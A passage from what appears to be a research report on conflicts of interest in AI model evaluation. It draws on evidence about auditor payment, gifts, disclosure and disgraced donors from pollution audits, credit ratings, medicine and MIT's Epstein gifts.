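Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) assembled about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models in *Evaluation Cards*. For 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so there was nothing to compare. In 181 cases, more than one organization had reported the same measurement, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than the study's 5 percent threshold. These figures do not show whether developers scored their own models higher. Different test settings could account for much of the divergence, and developers seldom publish their settings. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported a result, the developers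 documented none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the outside parties documented 17 percent.

Developers' own reports contain little outside evidence. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models and found that only eight included any third-party evaluation.

*Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products* (Husarek, Hess and colleagues, 2024) compares results by funder for one narrow medical use of AI, software that looks for broken bones in X-rays. In the four industry-funded studies that tested the software alone, it caught 94 percent of fractures and correctly cleared 86 percent of images without one. In the 11 other studies, the figures were 89 and 90 percent. If 200 of 1,000 images showed fractures, software performing at the industry-funded rates would find 10 more fractures and raise 32 more false alarms. Whether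 that is a better result for the seller depends on how hospitals weigh missed fractures against false alarms. The confidence intervals overlap, and Husarek and colleagues did not test the difference statistically.

The studies also checked the software against different standards. Two of the unfunded studies used CT scans, which can reveal fractures that X-rays miss, and the software caught only 42 percent of fractures in one and 72 percent in the other. None of the funded studies used CT. The harder test may explain some of the gap in results, and sponsorship may contribute to that difference if companies prefer to fund studies that use the easier test.

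### What comparisons by funder cannot show

Lundh and colleagues wrote that sponsorship "leads to" more favorable results, a stronger causal claim than their study design supports. Companies choose which drugs to test and fund large trials mostly when earlier ones went well, so their drugs may be better on average than those in other trials. Trials that compare two rival drugs provide cleaner evidence. If each drug beats the other when its own maker funds the trial, drug quality cannot explain both results. Researchers could similarly check whether rival AI companies' models each come out ahead in the tests their own developers fund.

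Companies also choose whom to fund, and this selection may account for part of the gap. Bak-Coleman and colleagues could not tell whether company ties had helped scientists become prominent or whether their prominence had attracted the companies.

Hidden funding makes a real gap between sponsored and unsponsored research look smaller. Suppose 80 percent of sponsored studies and 60 percent of unsponsored ones are favorable, a ratio of 1.33. If a third of the supposedly unsponsored studies have secret sponsors, that group's rate rises to about 67 percent and the ratio falls to 1.2. In social media research, 42 percent of the articles declaring no competing interests had ties, so a comparison based on authors' declarations could miss much of the difference.

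Sometimes no unsponsored version of the work is possible. In *Commercial Determinants of Replication Infeasibility in Computational Social Science*, Matias, Waldrip and Lazer (2026) found that 34 percent of the studies of technology platforms in three leading journals relied on special arrangements with companies. Nobody can repeat those studies without the company's permission. AI evaluators face the same obstacle with unreleased models. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes independent evaluation as dependent on the goodwill of a few companies, which control its terms. An evaluator that takes no fee may still be working on those terms, so sorting evaluations by payment alone could wrongly count it as independent.

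Drug trials are an imperfect guide to AI evaluations. The Cochrane ratios group companies' own trials with trials they paid for and compare both with all others, while an AI evaluator wants to know how accepting a fee changes an outside tester's results. A drug company's preferred result is also usually clear, whereas an AI company may want a high score for coding ability and a low one for helping to make a pathogen, and a donor who fears AI may welcome an alarming result. A comparison that counted every reassuring finding as favorable to the funder would miss bias toward alarming findings.

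## Experiments on who pays the auditor

Comparing sponsored with unsponsored work cannot separate the effect of money from the sponsor's choice of whom to fund, but an experiment that randomly assigns who pays can. Economists ran such an experiment on pollution auditors in Gujarat, an industrial state in India, in 2009 and 2010.

### How Gujarat's plants chose their auditors

Gujarat's High Court created the audit system in 1996 because government inspections did not seem to be enforcing pollution limits. Plants likely to pollute heavily had to hire a private audit firm every year. The auditors visited three times, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent their report to the plant and the state pollution regulator. A plant that filed no report risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

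Each plant still chose and paid its auditor, although the court had tried to limit conflicts of interest. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all agreed before the experiment that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. At those prices, some auditors were probably reporting measurements they had never made.

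### What the experiment changed

The study covered all 473 plants subject to these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw moved about half of them to a reformed system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor. This removed the future fees that give a client leverage in DeAngelo's account of auditing.
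2. A central pool of money raised for the study paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within two weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a repeat check but not where the checks would happen.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges' readings. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

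The remaining plants hired and paid their auditors as before. Late in the second year, the colleges also made unannounced visits to some of these plants. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with independent readings under both systems.

### False reports and pollution

Under the old system, auditors' readings bunched just below the legal limits. The table gives the share of readings for particulate matter, the fine dust and soot in chimney gas, that fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit.

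| Who chose and paid the auditor | Auditors' readings | Colleges' repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| The plant | 73 percent | 19 percent |
| The researchers | 39 percent | 14 percent |

Auditors hired by the plants reported that 93 percent of plants met the particulate limit, but 59 percent of the colleges' readings at those plants were above it. A made-up reading just under the limit saved the cost of measuring and was less likely to attract attention than a very low one.

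Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the colleges did. The reform reduced that gap by 23 points, or about 80 percent. It did not end false reporting, as the 39 percent in the table shows.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the reform. The result therefore cannot be due to firms that were more honest joining the reformed system.

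About six months after the last audits, pollution at the reformed plants was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower than at the others. Nearly all of the reduction was in wastewater, and most of it came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The dirtiest plants probably cut the most because accurate reports put them at the greatest risk of a shutdown. The regulator ordered or threatened one in over 70 percent of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10 percent of cases where it was less than 50 percent above the limit.

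The estimated effect on pollution is less robust than the effect on false reports. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the pollution effect, and capping the most extreme 1 percent of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings are real, because the same plants had a record of violations.

### Four changes at once

Every reformed plant received the whole package, so the experiment measured only the combined effect. The results would look the same whether random assignment or the central pool had produced the whole effect. Testing every combination of the four changes would have required 16 groups of about 30 plants each, and Duflo and colleagues judged their sample too small to test the changes separately.

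They also argue that the parts work only in combination. If a pool pays the auditors but plants still choose them, plants can look for a lenient auditor. If auditors earn more but nobody checks their work, they can keep the extra money and measure nothing. With checks alone, auditors still have a reason to be lenient, because leniency wins clients. Random assignment fails if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring.

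The reform added a bonus for accuracy only in the second year, so the timing provides some evidence about the bonus's effect. When the bonus began, the pollution that auditors reported at reformed plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. The bonus cannot explain the reform's whole effect, because auditors had already been reporting more pollution under the reform in the first year. The jump is also weaker evidence than the main result, because the bonus's start date was not randomized.

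Paying AI evaluators from a pooled fund therefore might not reduce false reports by 80 percent. If the company still chooses its evaluator, or if no tests are repeated, the arrangement would omit parts of the reform that may have been essential.

### When Standard & Poor's began charging issuers

A change in whom bond rating agencies charged came closer to isolating the effect of the payer. Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its ratings until July 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's had made the same switch four years earlier. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

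S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a rating category, and the difference disappeared. Moody's charged issuers throughout the period, so comparing the two agencies helps rule out the possibility that bonds had become safer. Jiang and colleagues estimate that the increase lowered the interest rate on a bond by about 0.1 percentage points, which saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

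Ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought S&P higher fees and for weaker bonds, whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. A general change in S&P's standards in 1974 would probably have affected other bonds too, so this pattern supports the explanation that issuers gained influence by paying.

Unlike the colleges' readings in Gujarat, the benchmark here, Moody's ratings, is not an independent measure of the truth, so S&P may have been too harsh before 1974 rather than too generous afterwards. Investors also have preferences about ratings. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors want those yields but must hold more capital against bonds with low ratings, so a generous rating helps them too. Replacing company fees with grants could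 likewise swap one bias for another if the new funder hopes for a particular finding.

### Factory audits and the choice of auditor

Clothing, toy and electronics brands hire auditors to check their suppliers' factories for child labor, blocked fire exits and wages below the legal minimum. The brand pays for some audits, and the factory or its agent pays for others. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyzed 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009.

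Auditors reported 8 percent fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid, a drop of roughly half a violation from an average of 6.5. The analysis compared audits of the same factory at different times, so lasting differences between factories cannot explain the gap. However, the study was mainly about other influences on auditors, and it did not randomly assign who paid. The brands usually decided, though interviews with people in the industry suggested that a factory's record of violations did not affect that decision.

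Some of those other influences mattered about as much as payment. Teams reported 4 percent fewer violations when they included someone who had audited the factory before, and all-female teams reported about 6 percent more than all-male teams. Training could matter more than payment. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine courses reported about one more violation than one whose best-trained member had taken two. An evaluator that refused company money but sent the same undertrained staff back to the same company could still miss many problems.

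The effect of payment in this study may be small because all the auditors worked for one company. If some factories picked a more lenient auditing company, their audits would not be in the data. The brands also nearly always chose which factories to audit, so a factory that paid had less control than a plant in Gujarat.

### Competition among emissions testers

Car owners in New York State can choose among thousands of licensed stations for the required emissions test. The state fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations cannot compete on price, but they can attract customers by passing cars that should fail.

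*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles of a station was associated with a rise of about 0.07 percentage points in its pass rate. Only 7 percent of cars failed, so one more rival led a station to pass about one in every 100 cars that should have failed. The first rival had the largest effect, roughly three times this size.

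The researchers did not observe cheating directly, but they looked for signs of it. Nearby rivals did not raise pass rates at stations that tested only their own fleets, such as those of police departments and utilities, because these stations had no customers to lose. The effect was also concentrated in cars from model year 2000 or earlier, whose tests mechanics could manipulate more easily, and it almost disappeared for newer cars.

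An inspection station had good reason to please drivers, because a driver whose car failed was 11 percent less likely to return the next year. Repairs and servicing could be worth thousands of dollars a year, far more than the test. A fixed test fee did not protect the result from this pressure when customers could take their repairs and servicing elsewhere. This supports the argument by Duflo and colleagues that a flat fee also needs a rule about who chooses the auditor.

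New York's experience suggests a risk for donors who try to strengthen AI evaluation by funding more evaluators while AI companies choose their own. New stations responded to competition more strongly than established ones, and a new evaluator seeking its first major client could feel similar pressure.

### Bias that auditors do not notice

The Gujarat auditors who invented readings must have known they were lying. But an auditor may also come to believe a judgment that favors the client, and penalties for lying would then have little effect. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports three experiments that tested whether this happens.

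The first experiment involved 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each read five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company being audited had hired them, and the rest imagined that they worked for an outside investor. Those who imagined working for the company approved the accounts 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for the others.

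No money depended on the answers, and no client would see them. The participants also had reason to be careful. They had recently moved from Arthur Andersen, which had collapsed after its conviction for obstructing justice, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". Even so, having an imaginary client affected their approvals. When they stated what the correct accounting would be, the difference between the groups was smaller relative to the variation in answers and could have been due to chance.

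The second experiment tested private judgment, using 112 paid members of the public instead of auditors. In groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each, they negotiated the sale of a company. After advising their clients, the advisers gave the experimenter a private estimate of the company's value. They earned an extra $3 if it came within $3 million of an expert panel's valuation of $14 million.

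Sellers' advisers privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. Both groups had seen the same information, and both would have earned more by being accurate. They knew that their role had influenced them but badly underestimated how much. Buyers' advisers thought it had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the experts'.

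Some advisers received a flat fee, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some hoped the client would reward them with future business. These arrangements made no significant difference to the private estimates. But the experiment had only about nine advisers for each combination of role and pay, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. In the third experiment, every adviser received a flat fee, and the gap between the two sides' private estimates was still about $5 million.

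Moore and colleagues conclude that people who have taken a client's side may find it impossible to become objective on demand. The advisers had to promote a client's interests before giving a neutral opinion, which an independent AI tester normally does not do. The conclusion fits better for an embedded evaluator who helps a company write the case for a model's safety and then judges that case.

The Gujarat results are more encouraging, since audit firms there reported more accurately under better incentives even as they kept skewing reports for other clients. The difference may lie in the task. An auditor can decide to take a pollution reading and write down the number, but valuing a company requires judgment. Incentives and repeat checks are therefore more likely to correct an evaluator's test scores than its opinions.

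### What carries over to AI evaluation

Gujarat's reform relied on a large supply of interchangeable auditors. Forty-two audit firms worked in the study's first year and 34 in its second, and more firms wanted the reformed work than the researchers could use. AI evaluators are fewer and more specialized. A random draw among organizations able to test for biological risks might have only one or two candidates, and dismissing a careless one could leave nobody to do the work.

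The repeat checks also needed checkers with no stake in the audit market. The engineering colleges served a different class of plants and never competed for the ones they checked. AI evaluators often compete for the same clients or collaborate with one another, so a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, which does not depend on companies' fees, might be a better choice.

AI evaluations are also harder to check than pollution audits. In Gujarat, auditors and colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same methods, so a large average gap between their readings was strong evidence of false reporting. AI evaluators have no comparable standard, and their scores for the same model often differ, as Reuel and colleagues found. Paying evaluators to agree with a checker could therefore penalize the team that looked hardest for dangerous behavior.

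Repeat checks would still work well for some tasks. A factory's emissions change from day to day, but a company can preserve the exact version of a model that an evaluator tested. A second team could then run the same prompts with the same settings and grade the answers again. This would catch invented or carelessly graded results, but it would not reveal that the first team had chosen easy questions.

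The legal power behind Gujarat's audits is the hardest part of the experiment to copy. Plants had to let auditors in, and the regulator could cut off their electricity. Even so, about 30 percent of the plants under the reformed system filed no report in the first year, and about the same share filed none in the second. AI companies control access to their models, so a company that could no longer choose or pay its evaluator could still limit an unwelcome one to three days with a restricted version of the model. To prevent that, whoever assigns the evaluator would also need the power to set the terms of access.

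## Experiments on gifts and on disclosure

The auditors in Gujarat worked for fees, but much of the money and help that AI evaluators receive comes as gifts. An organization that worries about a gift can refuse it, or accept it and tell the public. Researchers have tested both responses, mostly on students and doctors. Nearly all of this work concerns funders with a stake in the recipient's work, so it offers little guidance on disgraced donors.

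### A small gift and a worse decision

Malmendier and Schmidt (2017), in *You Owe Me*, tested whether a gift can bias a decision when it brings no prospect of future business and carries no information. According to the American Economic Association's *You owe me* (2017), 740 undergraduates in Munich took part. Some acted as decision makers, who earned a fixed 20 tokens a round for choosing one of two products for a client. In each round, one of the two producers could give the decision maker a gift, which cost the producer 1 token and was worth 2 to the decision maker. The producer who made the sale earned 16 tokens, and the other earned nothing.

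The products were lotteries with two equally likely payoffs, so decision makers could usually see which was better. In one round, the potential giver's product paid the client 5 or 15 tokens, while the rival product paid 13 or 19. Producers decided whether to give before they saw the products, so a gift could not signal quality. Players stayed anonymous and changed partners every round, and producers never learned which product the decision maker had chosen.

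Even so, a gift raised the chance that the decision maker chose the giver's product by 29 percentage points, compared with a version of the experiment without gifts. When a producer could have given a gift but didn't, the chance fell by 15 points. A gift still raised the chance by 27 points when the giver's product was worth 6 tokens less on average, as in the round described above. When decision makers bought for themselves instead of a client, a gift no longer led them to choose products that were this much worse.

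In a 2012 version of the paper, based on the first 356 students, Malmendier and Schmidt report that nearly all the decision makers strongly agreed that the giver wanted to influence them. They estimated that they had chosen the client's preferred product 64 percent of the time, which was almost exactly right. The advisers in Moore and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, badly underestimated their own bias. Telling evaluators that gifts influence people may therefore not help much, because someone who recognizes the purpose of a gift may still feel obliged to reciprocate. People may also be less candid with themselves outside the laboratory. Malmendier and Schmidt cite a survey in which 39 percent of medical residents thought that drug companies' gifts affected their own prescribing, and 84 percent thought that gifts affected other doctors.

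Malmendier and Schmidt also tried several remedies. For each version, the table shows how much more often people chose the giver's product after a gift, using figures from the appendix to their published article.

| Version of the experiment | Effect of a gift |
|---|---|
| Original | 29 points |
| The client learns about the gift and the choice | 22 points |
| The client learns about both, and punishment is possible | 21 points |
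| The gift is three times as large | 16 points |
| The client gives the decision maker a share of the profits | 25 points |
| The client could share profits but does not | 39 points |

None of these effects differs significantly from the original at the usual 5 percent level. The experiment therefore did not show that disclosure works, but it could have missed a moderate benefit. Disclosure seemed to help most when the giver's product was much worse, cutting the gift's effect from 27 points to 7, a difference just short of significance at the 5 percent level. This is one comparison among many, but it is plausible because favoritism is harder to excuse when the product is plainly inferior.

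The weaker effect of larger gifts is also uncertain. Decision makers may have expected a large gift and so felt less grateful for it, or the large gift may have made the attempt at influence more obvious. Either way, a policy that bans only expensive gifts could leave much of the problem in place. The result does not mean that large grants are safe, because the larger gift was worth less than a third of one round's wage, whereas a grant can pay an evaluator's whole staff.

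The students in Malmendier and Schmidt's experiment received their gifts personally, whereas a grant to an evaluator reaches its testers only as salary, and some of them may not know who gave it. Meals, travel and free subscriptions for individual testers are closer to the gifts in the experiment, so a policy that covers only gifts to the organization would miss the kind of gift for which the evidence is strongest. Removing the conditions from a gift would not necessarily remove the sense of obligation, since the gifts in the experiment had no conditions. The bias against producers who gave nothing also suggests that testers who receive free credits from one AI company might judge a less generous rival more harshly.

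### Meals and prescriptions

Public records in the United States show which companies give doctors meals. In *Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for medicare beneficiaries*, DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues (2016) combined these records with prescriptions under Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older people. Their analysis covered 279,669 doctors and four heavily promoted brand-name drugs. Meals made up 95 percent of the payments linked to these drugs, and the average payment was worth less than $20.

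Doctors who had received a single meal promoting a drug prescribed it more often than doctors who had received none. Their odds of choosing the promoted drug over others in its class were 18 percent higher for rosuvastatin, a cholesterol drug, and more than twice as high for desvenlafaxine, an antidepressant. Both drugs had low shares of prescriptions in their classes. Desvenlafaxine's share was 0.6 percent, and doubling the odds would bring it to a little over 1 percent. Doctors who received more meals, or more expensive ones, prescribed the promoted drugs even more often.

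DeJong and colleagues describe this as an association, not proof that meals change prescribing. Sales representatives may buy lunch for doctors who already like their drug. The dates make this harder to rule out, because the meals took place from August to December 2013 but the prescriptions covered the whole year, so some must have been written before the meal that supposedly influenced them. Meals also usually come with a sales talk, so any real effect could be due to the talk.

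Later evidence strengthens the case that payments have some effect. The NHS's *Are Financial Payments From the Pharmaceutical Industry Associated With Physician Prescribing?* reports that 30 of the 36 studies in a systematic review found a positive association between drug company payments and prescribing. I.M. Matters' *Pharma payments associated with increased prescribing, systematic review finds* (2020) reports that the timing of the payments suggested a causal link, as did the larger effects of larger payments. Malmendier and Schmidt found the opposite relationship between size and effect in the laboratory. Payments to doctors often include consulting or speaking fees that a doctor may hope to earn again, whereas the laboratory experiment deliberately removed any such hope.

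### Medical centers that restricted gifts

Between 2006 and 2012, many American academic medical centers restricted what drug company representatives could do on their premises. In *Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing*, Larkin, Ang and colleagues (2017) tested whether these restrictions changed what doctors prescribed. (Detailing is the industry's word for sales visits to doctors.) They followed 2,126 doctors at 19 centers in five states and matched them with 24,593 similar doctors not covered by such a policy. For each center, they measured the change in prescribing after the new rules and subtracted the change among the matched doctors over the same period. This removes the effect of anything that changed prescribing everywhere, such as a new treatment guideline.

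Before the policies, the average promoted drug had 19.3 percent of the prescriptions in its class. The policies were associated with a drop of 1.67 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 1.18 to 2.18), equivalent to going from 193 to about 176 prescriptions in a class with 1,000. The average share of drugs that representatives did not promote rose by 0.84 points. The decline in promoted drugs' share was statistically significant in six of the eight drug classes studied, which ranged from blood pressure drugs to antipsychotics.

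Eleven of the 19 centers regulated gifts, limited representatives' access to the building and set up a way to enforce the rules. Prescribing changed significantly at eight of those 11, but at only one of the other eight, whose policies lacked at least one of these measures. According to NIH's *Prescribing patterns change following direct marketing restrictions* (2017), the penalties at the stricter centers could apply to doctors as well as salespeople.

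The study does not isolate the effect of banning gifts, since the centers that changed most had adopted all three measures. Larkin still suspects that gifts mattered. Rea (2017), in *Restricting Pharmaceutical Reps’ Marketing Tactics Changes Physician Prescribing Behavior*, quotes him as saying that no center banned sales visits completely and that the most common restriction was a ban on meals and other small gifts. Larkin also acknowledged that the study could not definitively prove causation. The centers chose whether and when to adopt a policy, and a center that was already turning against drug marketing might have changed its prescribing anyway.

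This is still the most direct evidence on whether a gift policy changes professional judgment, because it measures decisions for real patients. The effect was modest, and a rule without enforcement may have achieved little. An AI evaluator that bans gifts to its staff should therefore also decide who checks compliance and what happens to someone who breaks the rule.

Restrictions can also block useful information. In an editorial quoted by Psychiatric News (2017), Colette DeJong and R. Adams Dudley warned that limiting contact with drug companies could deprive doctors of education about new drugs unless someone replaced it. Larkin and colleagues did not measure whether patients ended up better or worse off. AI evaluators have a similar problem because a company's engineers often know things about a model that testers need to learn. A ban on all informal contact might stop engineers from sharing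 this knowledge, though a ban on accepting meals would not.

*Barriers and facilitators to the uptake of new medicines into clinical practice*, a systematic review, cites a study in which gift restrictions appeared to reduce doctors' use of new drugs more than disclosure rules did. This suggests that restrictions influence behavior more, though using fewer new drugs is not always an improvement.

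### Does disclosure make advisers more careful?

Disclosing a gift costs much less than refusing it. Organizations hope that disclosure will make evaluators more careful, help readers allow for bias, and maintain trust, but it can achieve one of these without the others.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested how disclosing a conflict of interest affects advisers. People estimated the value of jars of coins after receiving suggestions from advisers who knew more about the jars. Advisers with a conflict of interest earned more if the estimator guessed too high. These advisers inflated their suggestions more when the conflict was disclosed than when it was secret, and estimators who knew about it generally did not discount the advice enough.

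Cain and colleagues offer two explanations for why advisers may exaggerate more when a conflict of interest is disclosed. One is moral licensing, in which advisers feel less obliged to restrain themselves because they think the audience has been warned. The other is strategic exaggeration, in which they raise their figures because they expect the listener to discount them. For example, an adviser might overstate a jar's value by $4 if the conflict were secret and by $8 if it were disclosed. A listener who did not know of the conflict and trusted the adviser completely would guess $4 too high. A listener who knew of it and subtracted $3 would guess $5 too high, and so would be worse off for having been warned. A follow-up paper, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), found evidence for both mechanisms.

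*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) discusses several other experiments with more encouraging results. Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when listeners learned how earlier advice had turned out and advisers could build reputations. Church and Kuang found that disclosure worked when listeners could also penalize the adviser. Sah found that disclosure reduced bias among people following a medical norm of putting patients first.

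Cain and Banker argue that these experiments made dishonesty too easy to recognize. Koch and Schmidt told advisers that the true value lay within a narrow range, so advice outside it was clearly a lie once listeners saw the range. In Church and Kuang's experiment, listeners who chose to impose a penalty could be sure it would fall on an adviser who had given bad advice. Real advisers can usually claim an honest mistake, and many believe their own biased advice. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but Church and Kuang acknowledged that their penalties might have less effect outside the laboratory. Research on competition for clients does not clearly settle whether disclosure helps, either. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, repeated the coin-jar task with advisers who had reputations to protect, and warn that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary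 when advisers compete.

The disagreement is mostly about when disclosure works. Disclosure seems to restrain advisers when somebody can detect their bias and hold it against them, which fits Malmendier and Schmidt's experiment, where disclosure affected obvious favoritism more sharply. An AI evaluator that names its sponsor faces a similar check if it publishes enough detail for others to repeat its tests. If it only gives an opinion that nobody can check, it is closer to the advisers in the coin-jar experiment.

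Moral licensing is probably a greater risk for AI evaluators than strategic exaggeration. Exaggerating to offset readers' doubts makes sense only for an evaluator who is trying to persuade them of a conclusion. But any evaluator might check a favorable result less carefully after writing the funding statement, assuming that readers will make up their own minds.

### Can readers correct for a conflict?

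To correct for a conflict of interest, readers need to know roughly how much it has biased the finding and in which direction. They then have to ignore part of what they have just read, which is difficult even when the information is obviously useless. Cain's dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes an experiment in which people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number and treated the result as a year. They then said whether Attila the Hun's defeat in Europe came before or after that year, and guessed the actual date. Their guesses moved toward the meaningless number, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

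In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim and colleagues gave internists summaries of invented drug trials, varying the quality of the methods and the source of the funding. The doctors recognized better methods, but they trusted industry-funded trials less at every level of quality. Their odds of being willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when industry had funded the trial as when the National Institutes of Health had.

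Trusting sponsored trials somewhat less is reasonable, given the gap between sponsored and unsponsored trials in the Cochrane review. However, the doctors did so even when the trials were rigorous. A reader who treats every company-funded AI evaluation this way will sometimes reject the most thorough test available.

John and colleagues found no such discount in *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (2019). In their randomized trial at a medical journal, reviewers who saw authors' conflict of interest statements while assessing manuscripts gave about the same ratings as reviewers who did not. The reviewers judged whole papers, while Kesselheim's doctors judged short summaries, which may have made the funding more noticeable. The reviewers may also not have known what adjustment to make, since a statement that an author once consulted for a company gives little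 indication of which part of the analysis to doubt.

Funding statements in AI evaluations would be more useful if they described what the funder controlled, because readers can do little with only the fact that a company paid. If readers knew that the company had chosen the tests, they could ask what the evaluator had left out, and if they knew it had seen a draft, they could ask to see what had changed.

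### Does disclosure restore trust?

Honest advisers can lose trust by disclosing a conflict. In *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal*, Sah and Feiler (2020) ran six experiments in which people received good advice and had enough information to recognize it as good. They were still more likely to want a different adviser if theirs had disclosed a conflict. In Kesselheim's study, doctors also marked down industry-funded trials, however good the methods were. These results suggest that an AI evaluator cannot count on sound work to win back the trust it loses by naming a company as its funder, although neither study involved AI.

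Disclosure sometimes increases trust in the person who discloses. Cain cites research in which investors found managers more credible, at least for a while, after they had disclosed bad news about future earnings. He suggests that a patient might likewise take a doctor's openness about funding from a drug company as a sign of honesty or expertise. The disclosure would then increase the patient's trust without improving the advice.

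People can also trust advice less and still follow it. In *The Limits of Transparency*, Loewenstein, Cain and Sah describe a "burden of disclosure", the pressure people feel to comply after an adviser discloses a conflict of interest, because rejecting the advice could look like an accusation of dishonesty. Cain and Banker note that the pressure weakens when people can decline the advice quietly. Someone reading an AI evaluation at home can ignore it without offending anyone, but a regulator who works closely with the evaluator may find that harder.

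The loss of trust also makes voluntary disclosure unfair to the evaluators who practice it. If one evaluator names its funders and a competitor with the same funders does not, readers may prefer the competitor. A shared requirement such as AEF-1's reduces this disadvantage if everyone follows it. Some organizations will respond by declining money they would be embarrassed to report. Others may rearrange their tie to a funder to avoid reporting it, as Cain found advisers would do even when it left them somewhat worse off. An evaluator could do this by routing a gift through an intermediary or splitting it into amounts below the reporting threshold.

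## Disgraced donors: universities and the FTX collapse

Experiments on gifts test whether a donor sways the recipient's judgment, but how a donor's disgrace affects the recipient is harder to study in a laboratory. Much of the evidence comes from inquiries that universities commissioned after a gift became a scandal. These inquiries cover only gifts that went wrong, so they cannot show how often a doubtful gift causes no trouble. But investigators with access to emails can establish who knew about the donor and why they accepted the money anyway.

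### MIT and Jeffrey Epstein

The financier Jeffrey Epstein pleaded guilty in 2008 to two sex offenses, one involving a minor, and served 13 months in a Florida jail. Federal agents arrested him on sex-trafficking charges in July 2019, and he died in custody the next month. After reporters revealed that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had taken his money, the university hired a law firm to investigate. *Report Concerning Jeffrey Epstein's Interactions with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology* (Braceras, Chunias and Martin, 2020) draws on interviews with 59 witnesses and a collection of more than 610,000 emails and other documents. It identifies ten gifts totaling $850,000, nine of them made after the conviction.

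| Date | Amount | Whose work it supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | $100,000 | Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research |
| June and December 2012 | $100,000 | Seth Lloyd, a professor of mechanical engineering and physics |
| May 2013 | $100,000 | Joi Ito, director of MIT's Media Lab, to use as he chose |
| November 2013 to September 2014 | $300,000 | Joscha Bach, an AI researcher at the Media Lab |
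| 2015 and 2017 | $125,000 | Neri Oxman, a Media Lab professor |
| June 2017 | $125,000 | Lloyd |

Epstein used the 2012 gifts to test whether MIT would accept his money, which other universities had refused since his conviction. He told Lloyd by email that he would send two payments "to see if the line jingles". Lloyd gave MIT's staff the name of Epstein's assistant instead of Epstein's own. The fundraising office learned of the conviction during routine research that November, two weeks before the second payment, but nobody told a senior administrator.

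Senior administrators learned of the May 2013 gift when a staff member alerted Jeffrey Newton, the vice president for fundraising, who consulted Gregory Morgan, the general counsel, and Israel Ruiz, the treasurer. The alert linked to a press release from Epstein's own foundation and a 2002 magazine profile, neither of which mentioned his crimes. Morgan asked whether there was any evidence of bad acts, and the staff member then found the conviction with a quick web search. Newton at first intended to return the money, but Ito objected. As a compromise, the three administrators agreed that MIT would keep the gift and accept more from Epstein, provided that the gifts were anonymous, relatively small and unrestricted.

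They wanted anonymity to prevent Epstein from using MIT to repair his reputation and to protect MIT's reputation. Nobody Braceras and colleagues interviewed could recall another case in which MIT, rather than the donor, had insisted on anonymity.

None of the three conditions held. Epstein's websites advertised his support for MIT. The gifts were supposed to be unrestricted, but most of the later money was for named researchers. The size limit also loosened, and in December 2014 Ruiz told Ito that gifts below $10 million would be acceptable, at least tentatively. Epstein visited the campus at least nine times between 2013 and 2017 without the senior administrators' knowledge.

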